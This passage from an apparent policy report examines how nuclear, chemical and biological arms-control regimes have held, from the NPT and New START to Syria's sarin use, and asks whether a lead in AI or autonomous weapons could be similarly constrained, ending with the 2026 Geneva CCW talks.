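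Foreign opinion might restrain a leader whose own public does not, but survey results suggest that allied publics might punish a nuclear attack less severely than Attlee's flight would lead one to expect. NSC-68, an influential American policy document of 1950, predicted that a nuclear war would lose more support abroad than at home. Schwartz (2024) tested this with surveys in the United States and India that varied which country used the weapon. According to Schwartz's summary in Lawfare, support was no lower when an ally or partner used it than when the respondent's own government did, and support for use by foreign countries ranged from 37 to 54 percent. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, and two countries do not represent the world.

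All these experiments measure the attitudes of people who would not make the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a review essay, accepts that the evidence suggests norms play a limited role in public opinion, but finds the theory behind the surveys too weak to explain why states have not used the bomb. A taboo could mainly restrain officials, so that nobody presents the nuclear option to the president. This is a fair objection to testing Tannenwald's account with surveys, but it doesn't undermine Sagan and Valentino's narrower conclusion that a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons in a hard war could probably count on public support.

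For a state with a decisive strategic advantage, it matters a great deal which explanation is right. Such a state could block or absorb retaliation, and it would have little reason to worry about setting a precedent because it would not expect anyone to become strong enough to follow its example. Only a real taboo would still hold it back, since a taboo does not depend on anyone else's strength, but the surveys support this explanation least.

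### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

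The main treaty behind this result is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties according to the United Nations (2026). Its terms are unequal. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised, in Article VI, to pursue disarmament. All other parties promised never to acquire any, and in return got access to civilian nuclear technology. Most countries still benefited, because the treaty meant that their neighbors would make the same promise and that someone would check that they kept it.

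The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance. Each non-nuclear party declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements, using seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. They try to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb early enough for other states to respond. The agency sets that amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. At first, inspectors looked almost entirely at what governments had declared. After the Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a large secret program alongside its declared one. The agency then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but signing it is voluntary.

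Supplier controls make nuclear material and equipment harder to get. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on what they will sell and on what conditions.

American protection may have mattered as much as any of this. West Germany, Japan and South Korea all had, or soon acquired, the industry to build a bomb. The United States promised to defend them, so they had less need for one, and it could threaten to withdraw that promise. It used this leverage on South Korea in the 1970s and also pressed Taiwan to stop its nuclear work. The strongest state was thus one of the nonproliferation regime's main enforcers, with a clear interest in preventing new nuclear powers because each would have reduced its freedom to act.

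Kennedy's figure of 25 countries makes the regime look somewhat more effective than it was, because he was counting countries that might become able to build a bomb, and many of them turned out not to want one badly enough. A government with no wish for nuclear weapons gives up little by signing a treaty against them. The treaty probably helped such governments go without them by reassuring them about their neighbors, but nobody can say how many of the 25 it stopped.

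The clearest failure of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is North Korea, which joined in 1985. In the early 1990s inspectors found that its account of its plutonium did not match their samples. A deal with the United States froze its reactor in 1994 but later collapsed, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003. It tested a bomb in 2006, and years of United Nations sanctions have not made it give up its weapons. North Korea is poor and weak by most measures, but using force against it would have been very dangerous. Its artillery can reach Seoul, and it borders China, which does not want it to collapse. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty.

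Supplier controls could slow the sale of reactors and enrichment plants, but they did much less to stop the spread of designs that one person could carry. Abdul Qadir Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from an enrichment company in the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them for Pakistan's program. He and his partners later sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea, buying what they needed from workshops and middlemen in several countries. Libya also received drawings of a warhead. The network operated for well over a decade before Western governments intercepted a ship taking centrifuge parts to Libya in 2003. Pakistan pardoned Khan the next year.

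Nuclear rules and promises have been applied differently to different states. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was created in response to an Indian nuclear test, yet in 2008 it exempted India from its main restriction on nuclear trade. The United States had pushed for the exemption because it wanted India as a partner and as a counterweight to China. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of the weapons, so it might not have been able to use them, but a government thinking of giving up an arsenal today would surely notice what happened to Ukraine.

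### Limits on the two largest arsenals

Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no deadline, and no inspectors check whether the nuclear powers are disarming. The agreements that set numerical limits on nuclear weapons came from direct talks between Washington and Moscow.

| Agreement | Signed | Main limit | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement | 1972 | Froze the number of long-range missile launchers | Expired 1977 |
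| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 | Allowed each side two missile defense sites, later one | United States withdrew 2002 |
| INF Treaty | 1987 | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | United States withdrew 2019 |
| START I | 1991 | 6,000 long-range warheads each | Expired 2009 |
| New START | 2010 | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each | Expired 2026 |

The United States and the Soviet Union began to agree on limits around 1970, when the Soviets had roughly caught up in long-range missiles. Before then, a freeze would have left the Soviets permanently behind, and an equal ceiling would have ended the American lead. At rough parity, each side could accept the same limit without admitting inferiority, and each expected that a further buildup would mostly provoke the other to match it.

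Arms control depended on cheating being difficult, as well as on parity. Missile silos, submarines and heavy bombers are large, take years to build and are hard to hide from satellites. In 1972 the two governments agreed to monitor each other with their own satellites and not to interfere with the other side's. This avoided the dispute over inspections that had helped to defeat the Baruch Plan. Soviet leaders accepted inspectors on their territory only in the late 1980s. Under New START, the two sides exchanged data on their forces twice a year, notified each other when weapons moved, and could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year.

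The early treaties limited launchers, which the United States and the Soviet Union could count by satellite. Both countries then put more warheads on each missile. The world's total kept rising for 14 years after SALT I and peaked in 1986 at about 70,000 warheads. It is now roughly 12,000, including retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, and the United States and Russia own almost nine-tenths of them.

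Treaties account for only part of the fall in nuclear arsenals. The end of the Cold War removed most of the reason for such large arsenals, and some of the biggest cuts happened without a treaty. START I and its successors still helped by making the reductions predictable and giving each side good evidence that the other was making them.

The agreements have been less durable when one side thought it could do better without them. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because it wanted to build missile defenses the treaty banned. Russia was then economically weak and could do little but protest, so in terms of the simple test, it could not raise q × C high enough to keep the United States in. The United States had a better legal case when it left the INF Treaty in 2019, since it had accused Russia for years of developing a banned missile. American officials also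 complained that the treaty did not limit China, which had many missiles of the kind it banned.

### After New START

New START had weakened well before it expired in February 2026. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation and the exchange of data broke down, although Russia said it would keep to the treaty's limits.

President Putin had offered to keep observing the central limits while the two sides negotiated. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that President Trump turned him down and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a "new era" of arms control that would include China. In September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says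 US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). By December there were still no negotiations, and no treaty limited either country's nuclear forces.

Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons when they met in Shenzhen on November 19. They declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and should not be fought, as all three governments had already said in 2022, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable and did not mention treaty negotiations. Putin acknowledged afterward that the declaration was not binding.

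China has always refused three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. In 2025 it had around 600 warheads and was building more, while the American and Russian military stockpiles each held roughly 4,000. Equal percentage cuts would keep China behind, as an early freeze would have kept the Soviet Union behind. The United States does not want to accept limits with Russia while China is free to grow. American and Russian forces were still about equal when New START expired, but parity between two states is not enough for a treaty if a third is catching up.

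The wider treaty is also under strain. The 2026 NPT Review Conference ended on May 22, after four weeks, without an agreed document, the third such failure in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) attributes the failure mainly to a dispute over a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under IAEA safeguards. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and did not put the text forward.

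How serious these failures are depends on what one thinks the conferences are for. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that all three failures came down to a single regional dispute and argues that the meetings should not focus on such disputes. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) is more pessimistic. Russia, China and Iran blocked even a modest text on improving the review process, and Russia wanted to delete a passage on North Korea's weapons, so something else might well have caused the conference to fail if Iran had not. The treaty remains in force, and no party has left because of the failures. It depends on inspectors and supplier rules, so it can probably survive several bad conferences.

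The failed draft suggests that the regime binds the nuclear powers less than other countries. Negotiators had already weakened much of its language on the nuclear powers' obligations, including disarmament, according to Inter Press Service (2026), but the sentence on Iran stayed in. For more than fifty years, the regime has subjected most countries to inspections and rules with some enforcement, while the nuclear powers have had a promise to disarm with no deadline and limits they negotiated with each other when neither side expected to get far ahead.

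Parity does not explain every case of restraint. In September 1991, as the Soviet Union was falling apart, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from around the world and take tactical ones off its surface ships. He did not ask for a treaty, and Mikhail Gorbachev replied with similar cuts eight days later. The United States was pulling ahead of its rival at the time, but Bush was worried that Soviet weapons would end up in the wrong hands, and only Moscow could lock them up. A state that is pulling ahead may still limit itself if its safety depends on something only its rival can do.

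## How well have the bans on chemical and biological weapons held?

The treaties on chemical and biological weapons are a better test than the nuclear regime of whether a rule can restrain a great power. They ban the weapons for everybody, including the United States, Russia and China, whereas the nuclear regime let the strongest states keep theirs. The chemical ban has held well between armies that could protect themselves and retaliate in kind, but badly for almost everyone else. The Soviet Union broke the biological ban on an enormous scale for nearly twenty years without being stopped.

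### From Ypres to Halabja

In April 1915 German troops near Ypres, in Belgium, opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it into the Allied trenches. By 1918 gas had injured about a million people and killed perhaps 90,000. In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, governments promised not to use poison gas or bacteriological weapons in war. They could still make and store both, and many reserved the right to reply in kind, so in practice the Protocol was a promise not to use these weapons first. It had no inspectors and no penalties. The United States signed it but did not ratify until 1975.

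Italy had ratified the Geneva Protocol, yet its aircraft sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and villagers in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, used gas in China from 1937. Neither Ethiopia nor China had enough gas masks or any serious means of retaliating.

The main European armies then fought the Second World War without using gas on each other, though Germany murdered huge numbers of people with it in its camps. All of them had prepared for gas warfare. Britain gave its civilians gas masks and planned to spray mustard gas on the beaches if the Germans landed. Germany had discovered the first nerve agents and made thousands of tonnes of one, tabun. The Allies had nothing like it, but Hitler's advisers suspected they did. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to study a gas attack on German cities, and they advised against it, partly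 because Germany would retaliate.

Iraq broke the pattern of restraint in the 1980s and faced few consequences. From 1983 it used mustard gas and later tabun on Iranian infantry, who often attacked in large numbers with poor protection. United Nations specialists confirmed this in 1984. The Security Council named Iraq in a statement in 1986 but imposed no sanctions. The United States was giving Iraq intelligence because it did not want Iran to win, and European companies had sold Iraq much of the equipment and ingredients. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed several thousand people. The Council's next resolution condemned the use of chemical weapons in the war without saying who had used them. In terms of the simple test, Iraq's gain from using gas (G) was large, and it had good reason to think the chance of a serious response (q) was close to zero.

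### How the Chemical Weapons Convention works

The Iran-Iraq War gave new urgency to talks on a full ban, and the end of the Cold War made one possible. Governments began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it entered into force in 1997. Members may not develop, make, hold or transfer chemical weapons, or use them even in retaliation.

The Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, so a state cannot escape the ban by inventing a new poison. In February 2026, five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been killed with epibatidine, a toxin found in a South American frog. The Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, replied that any toxic chemical counts as a weapon if someone uses its toxicity to kill or harm people (OPCW, *Opening Statement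 by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026).

A new member has 30 days to declare its weapons, the plants that made them, and civilian factories that handle chemicals on three lists. Schedule 1 covers substances with hardly any peaceful use, such as sarin. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, including phosgene and chloropicrin, which armies used as weapons in the First World War. OPCW inspectors visit the factories to check that nobody is diverting chemicals. At the sites where states destroy their weapons, inspectors watch the process and count what goes in.

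A state that wanted to cheat would leave its secret plant out of its declaration, so the Convention also provides for challenge inspections. Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory. The accused state may cover sensitive equipment but has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council of 41 member states can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. This is one of the most intrusive powers in any arms treaty, but no government is known to have used it. A government that accuses another and finds nothing looks foolish, and may have to open its own sites in return. American law also allows the president to refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds, even though the treaty does not.

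The trade rules have probably done more to persuade states to join. Members may not sell Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals to countries outside the Convention, and they need an end-use guarantee before selling those countries Schedule 3 chemicals. A country with a chemical industry therefore loses business by staying out. American chemical companies lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty partly for this reason.

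Since 1997, inspectors have verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons declared by eight states, according to the OPCW. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* reports that Russia held roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000. Russia finished in 2017. The United States finished on July 7, 2023, when workers at the Blue Grass plant in Kentucky destroyed its last sarin-filled rocket. It missed the original deadline by sixteen years because the work was costly and dangerous, but inspectors could follow it throughout.

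These figures cover only the weapons that states declared. The Malaysian Insight's *US destroys its last chemical weapons* (2023) notes that Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were still outside the treaty, and that Washington suspected Russia, Syria, Iran and Myanmar of having undeclared stocks. Less than six months after Russia destroyed the last of its declared weapons, a nerve agent from the Soviet-designed Novichok family poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, but Moscow denies responsibility.

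### Is it a taboo, or was gas never much use?

The political scientist Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that neither fear of retaliation nor military usefulness can explain the force of the ban. Many new weapons, such as the crossbow and the submarine, caused disgust at first, but militaries got used to them. Price thinks gas was different partly because governments at the Hague conference of 1899 had banned shells designed to spread it before anyone had a working version. When gas did arrive, it already had a reputation as something civilized states do not use on each other. He also doubts that mutual fear explains why Britain and Germany did not use gas on each other in the Second World War, since fear of retaliation did not stop them from bombing each other's cities.

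The historian Bret Devereaux argued the opposite in a 2020 essay, saying that modern armies gave up chemical weapons because they got little from them. Troops with masks and suits can survive an attack, the wind may blow the gas back, and soldiers who need to advance quickly don't want to cross ground they have just poisoned. Explosives are usually more effective. Gas caused only about 1 percent of military deaths in the First World War, even though both sides used it heavily for more than three years.

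The record of who has used gas, and against whom, supports Devereaux. Italy, Japan, Egypt (in Yemen in the 1960s), Iraq and Syria all used it on people who had little protection and could not retaliate with gas. Iraq did not use it in 1991 against the American-led coalition, whose troops had protective suits and whose leading members had nuclear weapons. If disgust were the main restraint, we would expect it to protect villagers at least as well as soldiers.

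But Price's account explains how other states react, which Devereaux's does not. Gas killed a tiny share of the hundreds of thousands who died in Syria's civil war. Barrel bombs and artillery killed far more, yet the United States threatened the Syrian government with air strikes, and later carried them out, over its use of gas. Those who use gas also nearly always deny it, which they would have no reason to do if nobody cared. The taboo may therefore do little to change what a government wants but still raise the chance that other states will punish it for using gas.

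### Syria as the test of enforcement

In August 2012, President Obama said that moving or using chemical weapons in Syria would cross a "red line." On August 21, 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area in the Damascus suburbs, and killed an estimated 1,400 people. The United States blamed Bashar al-Assad's government.

Obama had poor options for a military strike. An attack strong enough to endanger Assad would have made the United States responsible for whatever followed, including chaos or massacres, as The Century Foundation explains in its history of the episode. A weak attack might have achieved nothing. Obama asked Congress to authorize a strike but appeared not to have the votes, according to Fox News' *Timeline of Syrian chemical weapon use*. Before Congress decided, Washington and Moscow agreed on a plan for Syria to join the Convention and give up its chemical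 weapons. The Security Council made the plan binding on September 27.

The threat worked even though Obama might not have been able to carry it out. American bombing could have made Assad lose the war, so the harm he faced (C) was large enough that even a modest chance of it (q) was sufficient. Russia also wanted the deal because it would save Assad, its ally. Over the next year, foreign ships took about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals out of Syria while the war continued. The United States provided most of the money, and Russia sent armored trucks.

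The attacks continued, and government helicopters began dropping cylinders of chlorine, which states need not declare because it has so many ordinary uses. An OPCW fact-finding team concluded that chlorine attacks were systematic and widespread, but it had no authority to say who was responsible. *Chemical and biological security threats*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, identifies attribution as the fundamental difficulty. Inspectors can usually prove that someone used a chemical weapon, but it is much harder to prove who did it so conclusively that governments cannot keep disputing it.

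In 2015 the Security Council, with Russia voting in favor, created a joint team of UN and OPCW investigators to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. By October 2016 the team had attributed three attacks to the Syrian government and one to the Islamic State group. Russia called the findings unconvincing. When Western governments proposed sanctions in February 2017, Russia and China vetoed them (The World, 2017). In April a Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun. The investigators blamed the government for that attack too, and Russia used its veto to end their mandate in November.

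Three days after the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun, the United States, acting alone, fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base used to launch it. A year later a chlorine attack killed dozens of people in Douma, and American, British and French forces hit three sites connected with Syria's chemical weapons program. OPCW investigators have not attributed any later attack to Assad's forces, though they are still examining some allegations, including one from May 2019. The second round of strikes may have deterred Assad, but he was also winning the war by then and had less need of gas.

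No state has a veto in the OPCW, so its members were able to get around Russia's. In June 2018 they voted to let the organization's staff identify the attackers in Syria. The resulting team reported in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. According to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*, the Executive Council then gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved. Syria did not comply, so in April 2021 the members suspended its right to vote and hold office. Assad could easily tolerate this penalty, though it was the toughest the members had ever imposed.

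### What turned up after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared munitions, including bombs of the type used at Khan Shaykhun and rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to the Syrian state news agency's report *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026). In June Syria declared another production facility and a chemical used to make nerve agents. OPCW members restored its voting rights in July.

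In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under their supervision since 2014. The Algemeiner's *Syria Begins Destroying Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that the bombs belonged to a category covering unfilled munitions and related equipment. On November 23 a Syrian minister announced the destruction of a first chemical missile.

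Of the 26 problems inspectors had raised with Syria's chemical weapons declaration since 2014, 19 remained open at the end of June 2026. More than 100 sites may have been involved in the program, and inspectors had visited 20 by March. They have also had difficulties under a friendly government. In January, an OPCW team went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that it had asked the authorities to leave in place, but the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them on Christmas Eve and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them.

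Inspectors correctly suspected for a decade that Assad was hiding something, but they could not find it until he lost power. Verification gave other governments good reason to suspect Syria, but it could not disarm a state that had decided to cheat and had the backing of a permanent member of the Security Council. The threat of force in 2013 did far more to disarm Syria, though it removed only the weapons Assad was willing to admit to.

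### Russia in Ukraine

Syria was a weak state with a strong protector. In Ukraine the accused state is itself a nuclear power with a veto.

Ukraine has reported thousands of cases in which Russian troops used chemicals, mostly by dropping tear gas grenades from drones to drive soldiers out of trenches and shelters so that other weapons can kill them. Police may use tear gas, but the Convention forbids it as a method of warfare. OPCW experts have visited Ukraine three times to help and confirmed that samples from the battlefield contained the tear gas CS, but they did not say who had used it. The power to identify who used chemical weapons, which members gave the OPCW in 2018, applies only to Syria, and the OPCW's staff cannot open an investigation on their own initiative, as the director-general reminded members in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*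 (2025).

National governments have gone further. In May 2024 the United States determined that Russia had used chloropicrin as well as tear gas, and sanctioned Russian military bodies and companies. Britain sanctioned Russia's chemical defense troops and their commander that October, and the European Union imposed sanctions in 2025. Russia denies the accusations and says Ukraine is the one using toxic agents. It asked the OPCW in July 2025 to send experts to Russia, and in November 2026 its diplomats were still discussing the visit, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik.

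The sanctions had no visible effect on the battlefield. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence services reported that Russia was using chemicals more often. Russia was already under far heavier sanctions over the invasion itself, so the new ones could add little pressure.

Russia has faced diplomatic consequences. On November 24, 2026, it lost its fourth consecutive bid for a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, with 46 votes to Poland's 117 and Estonia's 111, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN. Its ambassador complained afterward that a politically united bloc now held more than a third of the seats. The defeats obviously annoy Moscow but haven't changed its soldiers' conduct.

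There is no public evidence that Russia has used nerve agents on the battlefield, though it probably could. The taboo or fear of NATO's response may explain this. It is also consistent with Devereaux's argument, since tear gas dropped into a dugout helps the Russian army in a way that a cloud of sarin near its own lines would not. Still, a great power has been violating the ban with less lethal chemicals for years and has been able to bear the consequences.

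### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons but has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

President Nixon ended the American germ weapons program in 1969, after advisers told him that it added little to the nuclear arsenal and that such weapons were cheap enough for much poorer countries to copy. Because the United States had already given up these weapons, it lost little by accepting a treaty it could not verify.

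The Soviet Union was one of the three depositaries of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it expanded its own biological weapons program soon after signing. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that passed for a civilian drug and vaccine business. Biopreparat and the military's laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, among other diseases.

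In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth, but some respected Western scientists found the meat story plausible, and nobody could settle the matter without a right to inspect the site. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed how big the Soviet biological weapons program was. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. The Soviet Union had violated the Biological Weapons Convention for almost the whole time the treaty had been in force.

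From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials said it would not catch cheats and would expose secrets of biodefense laboratories and drug companies. Other governments also had objections, but the American refusal ended the negotiations.

The American complaint was partly self-serving, but the technical problem is real. To fight with nerve gas, an army needs hundreds of tonnes of it, along with bunkers and filled shells that inspectors can count. A biological program can keep a few vials in a freezer and grow what it needs within weeks, using the same fermenters that make vaccines, so inspectors might visit every month and see nothing illegal.

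### Would an AI advantage meet the same conditions?

The chemical ban worked best where armies did not value the weapons much, inspectors could count the stocks, and the great powers wanted the treaty. The United States military did not value biological weapons much either, but the Soviet military apparently did, and inspectors have never been able to count the stocks.

AI differs from gas most in its military value. The United States destroyed nearly 30,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and was no weaker afterward. A state that gave up a large lead in AI would lose economic growth and scientific research along with military power. With G that high, the mild penalties that have kept most governments away from gas would hardly matter.

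Limits on AI would be easier to verify than a ban on germ weapons and harder to verify than a ban on sarin. Large data centers are visible from space, but outsiders can estimate their computing power only roughly, as Cottier and Bye's wide range for the Huawei site suggests. Inspectors inside could count the chips exactly but would still have trouble telling what the chips were computing, because the same hardware can run a customer service program or plan a cyberattack, much as one fermenter can make vaccine or anthrax. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy, and it is easier to hide than 75 gas cylinders.

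The United States or China would have to consent to inspections, and each has a veto in the Security Council. US law already allows the president to refuse inspections of chemical plants, so the United States is unlikely to welcome inspectors into its most advanced AI laboratory. China has been no more enthusiastic about foreign inspectors on its territory. If either country consented and later broke its word, the Russian case suggests that it would face few consequences beyond losing some votes in The Hague.

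A ban on particular uses of AI has better prospects. Nixon gave up germ weapons partly because they would have helped weak countries more than his own, and a state with a large lead in AI could reach the same conclusion about models that help people design pathogens. It could support strict rules against such models and enforce those rules on others, as the United States has done with nuclear proliferation. Such a ban might make everyone safer, but it would not reduce the leading state's advantage over other governments.

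## Do any norms or treaties on AI bind the leading states?

No treaty limits how powerful a state's AI may become, and none yet deals specifically with AI weapons. Most governments wanted to start negotiating a treaty on such weapons at a conference in Geneva in November 2026. Russia and the United States did not, and the conference's rules allowed either of them to block the negotiations.

### What happened in Geneva

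The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1980 and has 128 members, who add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon they agree to restrict. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used one. They have been discussing lethal autonomous weapons since 2014. In September, the members' expert group described these weapons as systems that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator stepping in, according to a Japanese news report based on the conference papers (日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026). A weapon falls outside this description if the people planning an attack choose the specific target and the moment.

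The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and to limit the rest. A treaty of some kind had broad support. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favor of one or open to it. On October 29, 163 states had voted in a General Assembly committee to urge CCW members to start negotiating. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China was one of nine that abstained. A government gives up very little by casting such a vote, and the totals have hardly changed from the previous year's resolution, which received 164 votes to 6 according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

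Members arrived with very different plans:

| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, a committee chair | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
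| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

In its working paper, the United States argued that states could apply a non-binding text without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology changed. It added that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown that new legal limits were needed. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, which gave the United States another reason to avoid binding limits.

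The CCW works by consensus, so a single objection blocks a decision. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They continued in informal sessions. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold works for a group that wants a treaty, so his judgments are partisan, but his account of the successive drafts is specific and agrees with the other reports.

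A clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the week. By Thursday evening its main provisions were in square brackets, which mark disputed text, and someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate." Supporters of a treaty kept making concessions through Friday night. At about 2 a.m. the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were removed by 3:30 a.m. The conference adopted the remaining text before dawn on Saturday, November 21.

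Press accounts divide the blame differently. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Politico's report that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, while the United States asked for five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Jurist blames both countries. The final document does not name the objectors, so these accounts rely on diplomats and campaigners who were there. The accounts are compatible, since Russia fought over procedure and particular words, and the United States had put its opposition in writing two weeks earlier. Russia's refusal was enough to block negotiations, so it is unknown whether the United States would have used its own veto. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, so Russia's refusal spared several American allies from having to block them openly.

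China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them as weapons that nobody could stop once launched and that would learn new functions on their own. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so a ban under this definition would barely restrict China.

The final document, numbered CCW/CONF.VII/11, instructs the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without prejudging its nature. The instrument is to spell out how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should carry them out. The experts will meet for ten days a year, starting on March 1, 2027, and report to the members in 2028. They must also recommend, again by consensus, whether members should adopt the result as a binding protocol. Politico reported that the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument, but that is true only of the main task.

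This goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate, which asked only for "a set of elements of an instrument," according to the text a Dutch diplomat reads out in Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Members also endorsed the elements the experts had agreed on in September. Under these elements, states should keep autonomous weapons under responsible human command, limit the targets, duration and area of their operations, and be able to shut them down where feasible. The ICRC complained that the elements mostly restate general principles and leave out both of the bans it wanted. Amnesty International UK reported that the previous review conference, in 2021, had also failed to reach agreement after Russian and American opposition.

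### Promises without a treaty

Governments have made several commitments on military AI, but none of those described below is binding or provides for verification. The main series of meetings on the subject is REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023.

| Commitment | What it asks of states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, 2023 | Use military AI responsibly and keep discussing it | Joined | Joined |
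| Political declaration on military AI, 2023 | Legal reviews, testing, senior oversight of the riskiest uses, a way to switch systems off | Wrote it | Has not joined |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, 2024 | Human responsibility for military AI and human control over nuclear use | Joined | Declined |
| Biden–Xi statement, Lima, 2024 | Leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans | Joined | Joined |
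| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, 2026 | Human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing | Declined | Declined |

Russia has joined none of them. Nearly 60 states had endorsed the American political declaration by the end of 2024, but most were allies and partners of the United States. Its first version included a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but American officials removed that promise before opening the text for endorsement.

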